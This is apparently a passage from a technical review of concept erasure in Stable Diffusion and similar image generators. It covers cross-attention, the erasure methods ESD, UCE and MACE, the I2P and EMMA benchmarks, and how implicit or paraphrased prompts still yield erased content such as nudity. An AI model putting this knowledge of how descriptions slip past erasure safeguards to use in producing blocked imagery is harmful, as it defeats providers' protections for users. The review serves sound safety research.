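# Do Image Generators Represent a Harmful Visual Concept Apart from the Words That Name It?

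## The question, and how a prompt becomes a picture

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Safety researchers have studied Stable Diffusion, an open model released in 2022, more than any other such model. It was trained on billions of captioned images from the web, and it can produce nudity, violence and other material that most providers want to keep out. A provider can refuse prompts that contain certain words. A developer can also change the model so that it stops producing a concept, which is called concept erasure. Most erasure methods specify the concept by a keyword. "Concept" here means a kind of visual content, such as nudity, cats or a painter's style, as distinct from any word for it.

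Prompts without toxic wording can still produce inappropriate pictures. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, collected 4,703 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion. An automatic scorer rated only 1.5% of them toxic, yet image classifiers flagged 39% of the pictures that version 1.4 made from them as inappropriate. Concept erasure reduces such content but does not eliminate it. On the same prompts, a table in *RealEra* (2024) lists 743 exposed body parts for the original model and 123, 182 and 111 after three well-known erasure methods, ESD-u, UCE and MACE. Some of what remains is harmless, since the counts include armpits, bellies and feet. Without those, the counts are 362 for the original model and 42, 62 and 36 after erasure.

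The same thing happens with harmless content. *EIUP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "a painting of starry night", which tends to produce an image in Van Gogh's style even though the prompt doesn't mention him. A prompt that leads to a concept without naming it is an *implicit prompt*.

Something inside the model must connect such prompts to such pictures. It could be a single internal representation of the concept, which many phrasings activate, or a collection of separate routes that happen to produce similar images. A safeguard aimed at a single representation would cover phrasings that nobody had thought of, whereas developers would have to find and close separate routes one at a time. Where a representation could sit depends on how the model produces the picture.

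### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion does most of its computation on a compressed version of the image. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. One compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and the other turns the latent back into an image. Working on latents greatly reduces computation with little visible loss.

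A further network, the denoising network, learns to remove noise from latents. During training the program takes a captioned image, compresses it, and mixes in random noise *ε*, whose strength depends on a randomly chosen step *t*. The denoising network receives the noisy latent *z<sub>t</sub>*, the step and the caption *y*, and has to predict the noise. Its training minimises the squared error

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right],$$

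where *ε<sub>θ</sub>* is the network's prediction and *τ(y)* is the caption in numerical form. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, asks for a prediction, subtracts part of it, and repeats this some 50 times before decoding the result. The early steps settle the composition and the late ones fill in detail.

A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this is the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with their captions. The encoder splits the prompt into at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a vector, or embedding, for each position. The denoising network receives the prompt only as these embeddings. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) express this formally by writing the model as *M = G ∘ τ*, a generator *G* applied to the output of an encoder *τ*. Two prompts with the same embeddings must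 therefore produce the same range of pictures, even if their wording differs.

The denoising network reads the embeddings through its cross-attention layers. Rombach and colleagues define them by

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

$$Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\qquad K=W_K\,\tau(y),\qquad V=W_V\,\tau(y).$$

Here *φ(z<sub>t</sub>)* stands for the network's current features of the half-made picture, the *W*s are learned matrices, and *d* is the length of each query and key. The queries *Q* come from the picture, and the keys *K* and values *V* come from the text. With the prompt "a cat on a sofa", each patch of the picture has a query, and the product *QK<sup>T</sup>* scores how well that query fits each token's key. The softmax turns a patch's scores into weights that add up to one. The patch then receives the weighted average of the tokens' values,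 so a patch where a cat is forming receives mostly the value at the "cat" position.

*Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Bae, Jo and colleagues, 2026) splits this operation in two. Queries and keys determine where in the picture a token acts. The value matrix and the output matrix that follows it determine what the token adds there, and together they form a linear map that is the same at every step. Because the encoder lets tokens influence one another, the vector at "sofa" may also carry some of the meaning of "cat", so an attention map for a single word doesn't reliably show where that word's meaning ended up.

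Cross-attention alone follows prompts rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced as a way to trade diversity for quality. Training leaves out the caption at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At each step of generation the program computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

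$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big),$$

where *c* is the embedded prompt and *s* the guidance scale. At *s* = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prediction with the prompt; practice favours higher values. Guidance multiplies every difference the text makes, wanted or not, so a faint association between a turn of phrase and a kind of picture can grow into a plain one. Schramowski and colleagues run the same arithmetic backwards as a safeguard. They compute a third prediction, from a list of unwanted things, and subtract a term that pushes the picture away from it. On their prompts the strongest setting cut the share of flagged pictures from 39% to 9%.

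All this describes a U-Net, the denoising network in older versions of Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use transformers instead, in which text and image pass through the same attention layers. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) notes that these models have no explicit cross-attention and add a second text encoder, T5, alongside CLIP.

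### Four tests of a representation

Suppose someone claims to have found a representation of cats in the denoising network. The evidence will concern activations, the numbers inside the network at a given layer and step while it makes an image. Four different things could be true of a pattern in these activations, and papers on the subject often establish one but claim more.

The pattern may be *readable*, meaning that a simple classifier can predict from the activations whether the image will contain a cat. This is the easiest property to show and the weakest. The classifier might be detecting fur or sofas, which appear with cats in the sample. Even if it is detecting cats, the network may not use the information in that form.

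It may be *shared*, meaning that the same pattern appears for unrelated phrasings, such as "cat" and "a small whiskered pet that purrs". It can be readable without being shared, because a classifier trained on both phrasings at once can succeed by learning a separate pattern for each. A better check is to train the classifier on prompts that name the animal and test it on prompts that only describe it. Agreement between phrasings is more informative in the early steps, when little of the image has formed. Late in the process, the latent already holds a nearly finished cat, and the network will have similar activations for all pictures of cats, whatever the prompt was.

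A pattern is *causal* if changing it changes the picture while the prompt and starting noise stay fixed. Bae and colleagues compared prompts such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style", found the components of the value-and-output maps that responded most to the difference, and set them to zero in Stable Diffusion 2.1. This removed the style, and amplifying the same components strengthened it. But almost any large enough change will alter a picture, so the test is whether the change is selective, for example removing a cat but leaving the sofa. Bae and colleagues found that removing more than 30% of the components could spoil the whole image. A causal result also doesn't show that different wordings share the same components. Their prompts named the painter, so we don't know from this experiment whether "starry night" uses those components too.

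Finally, the pattern may be *persistent*, meaning that it survives when a developer erases the keyword. A causal and shared pattern may not persist, because the erasure could destroy it, which would be the best outcome for a safety engineer. A pattern may also persist without being shared, if it belongs to a phrasing that the erasure didn't affect, or it may survive but no longer have any effect on the picture.

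### Rival explanations

The most interesting possible explanation is that the denoising network has a *shared visual representation*, a pattern somewhere in its layers for the concept itself, which words are only one way to activate. Such a pattern should pass all four tests, at least when the erasure has only cut the link from the keyword. It should appear when the concept comes from something other than text, such as a starting image, and altering it should remove the concept even for phrasings that weren't used to find the pattern.

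A simpler account is that different phrasings converge earlier, in the text encoder. CLIP's text encoder learned from pairs of captions and pictures, so its training favored placing phrasings that go with similar pictures close together. If the encoder has already merged the phrasings, the denoising network receives nearly the same embeddings for all of them, and a shared pattern in its activations comes from the encoder and is not evidence of a visual concept. This account predicts that closeness in embedding space will show which prompts produce the concept, that changing the encoder alone will deal with implicit prompts, and that the same change will not affect a concept that enters through an image. Farashah and colleagues lean toward this account. They call the encoder the entry point for meaning and cite earlier work which found that attributes are confined to a few components of the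 encoder but spread widely over the U-Net. That finding may show only that the encoder is a convenient place to intervene, because a concept spread over many layers of the U-Net can still be one pattern.

Alternatively, nothing in the network may represent the concept. The picture might result from *assembly out of harmless parts*. Fur, whiskers, pointed ears and a tail make a cat whether or not anything in the network represents "cat". For nudity, the parts would be skin, a body, a pose and the absence of clothes, all of which have innocent uses. A classifier could still detect the combination from the activations, so its success would not be evidence against this account. The account's distinctive prediction is that removing the concept would always harm neighbouring concepts, because it would damage parts that ordinary pictures need.

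Chen and colleagues took an implicit prompt, found the token whose attention map looked most like that of the missing word, and weakened it. This changed the entire figure, while weakening another token changed only the face. No single token carried the concept. This is consistent with assembly, but a text encoder that spreads meaning over all its positions would produce the same result. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against filters that look for one bad word than it is for assembly.

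The remaining explanation is *correlations in the training data*. If captions with a certain art vocabulary often accompany nudes, the model will learn to draw nudes for that vocabulary without learning what the words have in common. This explanation has better evidence than the others. Schramowski and colleagues searched Stable Diffusion's training data for the 100 images closest to phrases that combined a nationality with a neutral noun and contained no word for nudity. For one nationality, 90% of the images showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across 50 countries. When they gave Stable Diffusion the same phrases as prompts, that nationality again had the highest rate, at over 75% compared with an average of 35%.

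Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, tested three versions of the model on 1,334 risky prompts. The average share of flagged images fell from 20.9% in version 1.5 to 14.4% in version 2.1 and 11.3% in SDXL. The developers of version 2.1 had filtered adult images out of its training data, and it responded less to explicit words. But the names of certain painters and other art terms still produced nudes, sometimes even when the prompt specified clothes. Wu and colleagues suppose that the older versions had formed a superficial link between art terms and nudity. They examined 29 prompts with SDXL, mostly art-related, and all of them produced safe pictures in a plausible style. However, they had chosen these prompts from those on which SDXL did better, so the result doesn't measure how often the link has disappeared. SDXL also has a U-Net three times as large, and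 its makers have not disclosed its training data, so the comparison can't show whether the improvement came from the larger network or from the data.

Correlation explains how the link arose, whereas the other three explanations concern where it is in the model. A link learned from art captions must still be in the encoder, the denoising network or both, and it may well lead to a representation that other phrasings also reach. Correlation rivals the other explanations only in a strong form, in which each phrasing has its own learned path to the picture. In that case, whether the concept appears should depend on the particular words used rather than their meaning. A painter's name would produce it more reliably than an accurate description that no caption had used. Patterns found with one phrasing should fail on another, and retraining on different captions should change which phrasings work.

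### The prompts and the detectors

Most of the experiments rely on the same few tools. One is I2P (inappropriate image prompts), a prompt set built by Schramowski and colleagues. They searched Lexica, a public gallery of Stable Diffusion images, for 26 terms covering seven kinds of content (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity), and kept the prompts behind the top 250 results for each term. Lexica's search compares the query with the image, so a prompt could enter the set because of what its picture showed, regardless of its wording. Between 34% and 52% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from these prompts counted as inappropriate, depending on the category.

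In *Disciplined Diffusion*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) conclude from the classical or painterly look of the resulting pictures that these prompts bring out nudity through indirect stylistic cues rather than direct vocabulary. Their four displayed examples are thin evidence, but two other findings support the conclusion. Wu and colleagues found that art-related prompts with only implicit sexual terms predominated in a sample of I2P and two similar collections. Schramowski and colleagues saw no apparent link between frequent words in the prompts and inappropriate pictures.

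Still, I2P mixes implicit prompts with many explicit ones, as Chen and colleagues note. The 1.5% figure for toxicity does not settle the matter, because a prompt can name the concept without being toxic. A sober request for a painted nude, for example, may not be scored as toxic. *Position: Towards Implicit Prompt For Text-To-Image Models* (2024) also notes that the field has no rigorous definition of an implicit prompt, and that what counts as implicit varies with culture. Because the set is mixed, a low overall score on I2P may reflect success with the prompts that name the concept.

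Researchers mostly judge the pictures with NudeNet, which detects body parts, labels each as covered or exposed, and gives each detection a confidence score. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced ESD, generated 4,703 images from I2P and compared NudeNet's detections before and after erasure. *ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) uses much the same procedure. But the rules for counting differ between papers. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counts any exposed part detected with a confidence above 0.45. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.6 and includes feet, armpits and bellies. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses 0.7 and counts only four explicit labels. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free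 Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 because lower values produced false alarms. A clothed person with bare feet can count as nudity in one paper but not in another, so scores from different papers are not comparable.

The detector, NudeNet, misses many nudes and also flags images that contain none. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, tested it on labelled images. When it flagged a generated picture it was right 99.6% of the time, but it caught only 57% of the generated nudes and about half of those in real photographs. *VisualErase* (2026) reports apparent false alarms. NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 images from an erased model under attack, while a stricter procedure, which checked for recognizable explicit anatomy, found none. The stricter procedure had missed four of 19 positives in a set of 83 images, so it may have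 missed some here too. Both results can be right. Liu and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that about half their test images were nudes, so a few false alarms would be a small share of the detections. An erased model may produce hardly any nudes, and then false alarms can make up most of the detections. Such errors could easily explain a difference of a few points between two erasure methods, but they can't easily explain a fall from 362 detections to 36.

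The other common judge is Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images in general. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022) built it by steering CLIP with prompts learned from images that people had rated. Schramowski and colleagues combined it with NudeNet and warned that it flags some harmless pictures. They estimated the combined judge's false alarm rate at about 9%, roughly the overall share of images still flagged under their strongest safeguard. Liu and colleagues found that Q16 caught fewer than 6% of generated nudes, largely because detecting nudity is outside its purpose. *UnsafeBench* (2024), a comparison of image safety classifiers, does not list sexual content among the categories Q16 covers. On the categories it does cover, Q16's F1 scores range from 0.475 to 0.784, where 1 is perfect.

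Nudity is by far the most common harmful concept in this research, partly because a detector for it exists. The usual model is Stable Diffusion 1.4, which *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) calls the most widely used backbone in earlier erasure studies. New papers still used it as a baseline in November 2026, four years and several generations of image models after its release. Results on it do not always carry over, even to closely related models. *AEGIS* (2026) repeated its erasure experiments on version 2.1, which has a different text encoder and filtered training data. Two older methods removed nudity slightly better on 2.1 than on 1.4, but the paper's own method did worse. Every method was less robust on 2.1 when the target was Van Gogh's style or churches.

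## Erasing a word, then describing the thing without it

A developer who wants to erase dogs from Stable Diffusion usually gives the erasure program one word, "dog". The easy check is to prompt the edited model for a dog. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) also tested the prompt "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail", and the model generated images of dogs. Whether this means that a representation of dogs survived in the model depends on what the erasure changed.

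Four methods from 2023 and 2024 established the approach: ESD, Concept Ablation, UCE and MACE. They are still the usual comparisons. Han and Li compared their 2026 method with ESD, Concept Ablation and MACE, among others. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses UCE as a baseline for newer models, *Empty SPACE* (2026) builds on UCE's objective, and *MOSAIC* (2026) adapts MACE to a transformer for comparison.

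### Changing what the network predicts

ESD, the method of *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, runs classifier-free guidance in reverse. It trains a copy of the denoising network to steer away from the concept whenever the prompt is the keyword *c*:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\big].$$

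*θ\** stands for the original weights, which stay frozen, *θ* for the weights of the copy being trained, and *η* for the strength of the erasure. The term in brackets is the direction in which the keyword pushes the picture, and the minus sign reverses it. At each of 1,000 training steps, the copy produces a half-finished picture from the keyword. The frozen network then predicts the noise in that picture with and without the keyword, and the program adjusts the copy so that its own prediction moves towards the right-hand side of the equation. This training needs no photographs or captions.

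The formula comes from the broader aim of making every picture less probable in proportion to how strongly it shows the concept, regardless of the prompt. But the training applies the formula only when the keyword is the prompt, so the effect isn't guaranteed to carry over to other phrasings.

How far the erasure extends beyond the word depends partly on which weights the program trains. One variant, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, and the other, ESD-u, changes the rest of the U-Net. The paper compares two similar pictures of cars, one from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. Cross-attention contributed to the car when the prompt included the word, while self-attention, which passes information between patches of the picture, contributed in both cases. The paper therefore recommends ESD-x for erasing a named painter's style and ESD-u for erasing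 nudity, which often appears when the prompt doesn't mention it. However, erasing "Van Gogh" with ESD-u also removed aspects of his style from pictures in other painters' styles. So a method can use a word to specify a concept and still change parts of the network that don't receive the word directly.

Concept Ablation replaces the concept with something broader. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, pair a keyword with an *anchor*, such as "Grumpy Cat" with "cat" or "Van Gogh painting" with "painting". They generate about 1,000 pictures from prompts containing the anchor, add noise to them, and train the network to make the same prediction for both prompts:

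$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[w_t\,\big\lVert\,\mathrm{sg}\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_a,t)\big)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\big\rVert\Big],$$

where *c<sub>a</sub>* is the anchor prompt, *w<sub>t</sub>* a weight for each step, and sg means that the program treats the anchor prediction as a fixed target. After training, a request for Grumpy Cat produces some other cat.

Kumari and colleagues reported the weakness themselves. After they ablated Van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his painting. They could remove that too by ablating the title, but only once they knew about it. They had the same problem with pictures the model had memorised from its training data. They used ChatGPT to paraphrase the captions as harmless anchors, but in many cases the paraphrases also produced the memorised picture.

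The standard loss shows the network noisy pictures of the anchor, so the network never trains on anything that looks like a Van Gogh. Kumari and colleagues also tried a variant that uses noisy pictures of the target, and it removed some famous paintings that the standard version still produced when prompted with their titles. The evidence is a handful of sample images, but it suggests that the pictures used in training matter as well as the prompts.

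### Editing the matrices that read the text

UCE needs no training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit the key and value matrices of cross-attention. Call either matrix *W*. The developer supplies a set *E* of embeddings *c<sub>i</sub>* to erase, an anchor *c<sub>i</sub>\** for each, and a set *P* of embeddings *c<sub>j</sub>* to preserve. The new matrix minimises

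$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-W^{\mathrm{old}}c_i^{*}\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\mathrm{old}}c_j\rVert^2 .$$

The first sum asks each keyword to produce what its anchor used to produce, and the second asks everything on the preserve list to stay as it was. This is ordinary least squares. Setting the derivative to zero and solving for *W* gives

$$W=\Big(\sum_{E}W^{\mathrm{old}}c_i^{*}c_i^{T}+\sum_{P}W^{\mathrm{old}}c_jc_j^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^{T}+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^{T}\Big)^{-1}.$$

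The edit takes less than a minute. The anchor for a painter might be "art", while Gandikota and colleagues use the empty prompt for nudity. They could erase 100 painters at once with little loss of quality, but erasing 500 badly degraded the images. The formula uses only the embeddings of phrases the developer listed, and no pictures.

*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) goes further towards removing everything a keyword brings with it, including the meaning that the text encoder has spread to other positions in the prompt. Lu, Wang and colleagues demonstrated this spread by replacing the embedding at "puppy" with the one at the end of the prompt, after which the model still drew a puppy. Their method therefore begins with the surrounding words. To erase airplanes, a closed-form edit makes the other words in an airplane prompt produce the keys and values they would produce if the prompt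 said "sky" instead.

The next step targets the keyword itself. The model generates eight pictures of the concept, a segmentation program marks the image patches that contain the object, and training reduces the attention from those patches to the keyword's tokens. This training changes the matrices through a LoRA module, a small low-rank addition to the weights. It focuses on the later steps of generation because the early steps set outlines that an erased person, for example, shares with other people. A further closed-form step merges the modules for up to 100 concepts into one model.

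Lu and colleagues aim for what they call generality, meaning that a concept should disappear however a prompt expresses it. In practice, they define this as blocking synonyms. Their method doesn't need a list of synonyms, but the part that suppresses attention trains only on the keyword's own tokens, and a description that avoids the keyword contains none of them.

### A toy example

Three text vectors are enough to show what can go wrong. Let *t*<sub>1</sub> stand for the keyword "cat", *t*<sub>2</sub> for a paraphrase, and *t*<sub>3</sub> for the anchor "animal". Suppose they are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and they are at right angles to one another. Suppose also that the matrix *W* sends both the keyword and the paraphrase to the same visual vector *v*, which makes a cat, and sends the anchor to *a*:

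$$Wt_1=v,\qquad Wt_2=v,\qquad Wt_3=a.$$

To erase the keyword, change the matrix to

$$W'=W+(a-v)\,t_1^{T}.$$

Multiplying this by each vector in turn gives

$$W't_1=v+(a-v)=a,\qquad W't_2=v+0=v,\qquad W't_3=a.$$

"Cat" now produces a generic animal, and the paraphrase still produces a cat. UCE's closed form gives exactly this matrix if the developer erases *t*<sub>1</sub> and preserves the other two vectors. A developer is unlikely to preserve a paraphrase on purpose, but the paraphrase also stays at *v* if a general penalty on changing *W* replaces the preserve list, because the edit still acts only along *t*<sub>1</sub>.

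Real phrases usually overlap partly with the keyword. For example, the phrase 0.6*t*<sub>1</sub> + 0.8*t*<sub>2</sub>, which also has length one, produces 0.6*v* + 0.8*v* = 1.4*v* before the edit. Afterwards it produces 0.6*a* + 0.8*v*, a weaker cat mixed with the generic animal. The edit changes a phrase's output in proportion to the phrase's overlap with the keyword.

When a map sends many inputs to one output, redirecting one input doesn't change the output, and the other inputs still lead to it. In the toy model, *v* is a shared representation, so erasure that targets a word leaves *v* unchanged. But we would expect a paraphrase to survive the edit whether it led to *v* or to a separate vector *v*<sub>2</sub> that happened to produce a similar cat, so its survival doesn't show that the representation is shared.

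The example rules out the possibility that the text encoder had already merged the two phrases. If it had, *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub> would be nearly the same vector, and the edit would have redirected both.

### Names and descriptions in EMMA

The fullest comparison of names with descriptions is EMMA, which Wei and colleagues prepared for CVPR 2026. It covers 206 concepts: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 painters' styles, 30 company logos, and the seven kinds of unsafe content in I2P. They tested the four methods above on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Forget-Me-Not, another early method, on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

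The prompts include the plain name, compounds such as "cutecat", ten synonyms per concept (none for celebrities and painters), five short descriptions and five long ones. ChatGPT, told not to use the name, wrote the short descriptions and then added detail to make the long ones. To check that people would understand them, Wei and colleagues gave 94 descriptions to four native English speakers, who had to pick the right concept from five. They picked correctly 91% of the time with short descriptions and 93% with long ones. For unsafe content, the figures were 79% and 89%.

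Each edited model then made 30 pictures per prompt, and a detector checked each picture for the concept. The erasing score is the percentage of pictures in which the detector did not find it. An unedited model should score low, and one with the concept perfectly erased should score 100.

| | Objects, name | Objects, long description | Unsafe, name | Unsafe, long description | Celebrities, name | Celebrities, long description |
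|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 5.7 | 23.2 | 47.1 | 60.6 | 10.3 | 92.5 |
| ESD | 89.7 | 61.7 | 80.5 | 70.7 | 96.8 | 97.9 |
| UCE | 82.6 | 73.8 | 62.4 | 66.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| MACE | 98.6 | 70.5 | 81.4 | 65.5 | 97.3 | 97.6 |

On objects, MACE's score falls from 98.6 for names to 70.5 for long descriptions. The unedited model is also a little worse at drawing objects from descriptions, so the 70.5 overstates the effect of the erasure. One way to correct for this is to count only the pictures in which the unedited model drew the object. MACE removed the object from 99% of these with names and 62% with long descriptions. The share fell from 82% to 66% for UCE and from 89% to 50% for ESD.

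The results for unsafe content show more clearly why the comparison has to include the unedited model. Its score rises from 47.1 on names to 60.6 on long descriptions, because the descriptions are less likely to produce unsafe pictures in the first place. UCE's score also rises, from 62.4 to 66.7, but its lead over the unedited model shrinks from 15.3 points to 6.1. MACE's lead falls from 34.3 points to 4.9. ESD's falls from 33.4 to 10.1, which is still the largest lead on long descriptions. MACE removed 65% of the unsafe pictures that came from names and 12% of those that came from long descriptions. ESD removed 63% and 26%, and UCE 29% and 15%.

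These figures average seven categories, from sexual content to illegal activity, so they aren't results about nudity specifically. The instructions to ChatGPT required the long unsafe descriptions to be indirect and "fully safe", so some may describe nothing that a model should refuse. One of the detectors, Q16, is known to flag harmless pictures. If it flags a fixed number of them whatever the method, these false alarms make up a larger share of the count for descriptions, and the true removal rates would be somewhat higher.

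The unedited model can draw a celebrity from the name but almost never from a long description of that person's career and appearance, so the erasure had very little to remove, as Wei and colleagues point out. Every method scores above 97 on these descriptions in the table, but the unedited model already scores 92.5. It produced the right face in the other 7.5% of pictures. UCE removed nearly all of these, while ESD and MACE removed about 70%. Perhaps those few descriptions lay close to the name in the text encoder. They may also concern only a handful of very famous people.

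The other two methods hardly erased the name, so their results on descriptions can't show whether erasure generalises. Concept Ablation scored 16.5 on object names and Forget-Me-Not 5.8, close to the unedited models' 5.7 and 7.3.

The detector's accuracy is a serious concern for the object scores. Wei and colleagues labelled a sample of pictures by hand, covering four erased objects, and found that the detector was right 97% of the time on the original model's pictures but only 65% to 70% of the time on pictures from the erased models. The two alternatives they tried, CLIP and a captioning model, did worse. With about a third of the labels wrong, a difference of a few points between UCE and MACE is not meaningful, and even MACE's 28-point fall would be more convincing if people had judged the pictures.

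### Did only the link to the name disappear?

Wei and colleagues conclude that current methods "only superficially remove concepts", and recommend erasing a concept's representation in the model's internal space rather than particular tokens. The idea is that erasure cut the link from the name and left the representation intact. EMMA's results don't fully support that explanation, because between half and two thirds of the described objects disappeared as well. An edit that cut only the link from the name would have left the descriptions unaffected, like *t*<sub>2</sub> in the toy example.

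Descriptions may fail partly because erasing an object makes the model worse at drawing similar ones too. A description of a bicycle would then fail for the same reason as a request for a motorbike. EMMA tests this by prompting models for objects that resemble the erased one. The unedited model drew them successfully 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.0% after erasure with UCE, 79.4% with MACE and 74.6% with ESD. UCE did the least damage to similar objects but removed the largest share of objects from long descriptions, while ESD did the reverse. General damage therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason descriptions stopped working. The comparison is also slight evidence against the idea that models assemble a concept out of harmless parts, which predicts that removing the concept always harms neighbouring ones. Both conclusions are tentative because they rest on only three methods.

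The text encoder can't have merged names and descriptions completely, for the reason the toy example gives, but it may well have merged them in part. If so, an edit should work best on the name, less well on synonyms and worst on long descriptions, as the overlap with the keyword declines. MACE fits this pattern. It removed 99% of objects prompted by name, 84% by synonym, 67% by short description and 62% by long description. UCE fits it less well, at 82%, 66%, 69% and 66%. A proper test would measure each phrase's overlap with the keyword.

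The descriptions also name visible parts, which a model could assemble into the right picture without representing the whole. The one for dogs mentions a wagging tail, and one for the Converse logo mentions canvas high-tops and a star in a circle. Descriptions that identify a thing by its use or history would be a harder test.

EMMA gives the clearest evidence on training-data correlations. Its unedited model drew the right everyday object in 77% of the pictures from long descriptions, which ChatGPT had newly written for the benchmark. Such descriptions would seldom work if each phrasing depended on its own training captions, so something must connect unfamiliar phrasings of everyday objects with the picture. For painters and celebrities, long descriptions produced the right style only 11% of the time and the right person 7.5% of the time, so the name is nearly the only wording that works.

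All of this is consistent with a visual representation shared by many phrasings. But EMMA records only prompts and finished pictures, so it doesn't distinguish a shared representation from separate mechanisms that produce similar pictures.

### Other phrasings and newer methods

In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) had a language model write about 10,000 prompts for each of 33 concepts, mixing explicit and implicit wording, and measured how often the concept appeared. For unsafe content the rate was 64.7% with unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5, 60.3% with UCE, 34.4% with MACE and 34.3% with ESD. They also translated 1,000 prompts per concept into five European languages, which changed the words but kept the meaning. The unedited model understood the translations less well and produced unsafe content in 32.2% of the pictures. With ESD the rate was 15.9%, about half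 the unedited rate, as in English. With MACE it was 35.4%, so the erasure no longer had any effect.

This is what we would expect if MACE's edit is tied to the English keyword and ESD's is not, particularly if the ESD model was the ESD-u variant. But damage to MACE's pictures could also explain the result. They matched ordinary prompts very poorly after MACE erased unsafe concepts, and the detector was again Q16, which may have flagged damaged pictures.

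Newer methods do better on both named concepts and implicit prompts, though tests seldom use the same concept for both. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, first erased five everyday categories, such as airplanes and cats, and asked for them by name. A classifier recognised the erased category in 98.1% of the unedited model's pictures, 14.0% of UCE's, 8.3% of MACE's and 4.6% of those from their own method, OCE. They then erased nudity and used prompts from I2P as an implicit test. The rates of detected sexual content were 52% for the unedited model, 24% for UCE, 21% for MACE and 11% for OCE. (The unedited model produces far less nudity on I2P as a whole, so these prompts were presumably selected for sexual content.) All three methods look weaker on the implicit test, but the two tests used different concepts, which may explain the difference.

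UCE adds a correction to *W* that depends on the incoming text vector, while OCE multiplies *W* from the left by a rotation *P*, which rotates every output. In the toy example, the keyword and the paraphrase would both end up at *Pv*, since both had already become *v*. Sun and colleagues chose the rotation to preserve the angles between the network's weight vectors, but its success on I2P is what we would expect if explicit and implicit prompts shared an output. This isn't strong evidence, because OCE also left only a third as many named objects as UCE, so it may just be better at erasing in general, with no special advantage on implicit prompts.

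AdvUnlearn and STEREO, which train against prompts designed to defeat the erasure, reached even lower rates on the same I2P test, 4% and 1%, but made ordinary pictures somewhat worse. So erasure doesn't have to fail on implicit prompts, at least for nudity on this model.

The most direct 2026 comparison for a single concept uses the video game character Mario. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) erased him with AP, an output-matching method from 2024, and had a vision-language model rate how closely the pictures resembled him, out of 100. The average was 12.7 on a general set of prompts and 38.1 on prompts that left out his name. Training on many prompts instead of one lowered the scores to 8.6 and 33.8. All of those training prompts still contained his name, in different contexts, which may be why prompts without it remained so effective at producing him.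 The paper gives no score for the unedited model on either set, so we don't know how much the erasure reduced the resemblance on either one.

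## Where cross-attention turns text into an unsafe image

To find out how a description leads to the concept, researchers have to look inside the model. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, the prompt affects the image only through cross-attention, so several groups have looked there for the point at which text produces a cat, a painter's style or a nude.

### Attention maps

The earliest tool was a heat map for each word. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) took the scores that link every patch of the picture to every token, enlarged them to the size of the picture, and added them up over all layers, steps and attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation, each with its own matrices). To check the maps, they outlined the objects in 200 generated pictures by hand. The maps for the nouns overlapped with these outlines by about 60%, compared with about 20% for a map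 that covers the whole picture.

Such a map shows where a word affects the picture but not what it adds there. Two words could have identical maps even if one contributes a colour and the other a species. The maps are also least precise for descriptive adjectives, such as "nude". Tang and colleagues found that the maps for descriptive adjectives cover much more of the picture than the maps for the nouns they modify, and that changing only the adjective changed the entire picture, even with the layout held fixed. A prompt that implies nudity without naming it has no such word to map.

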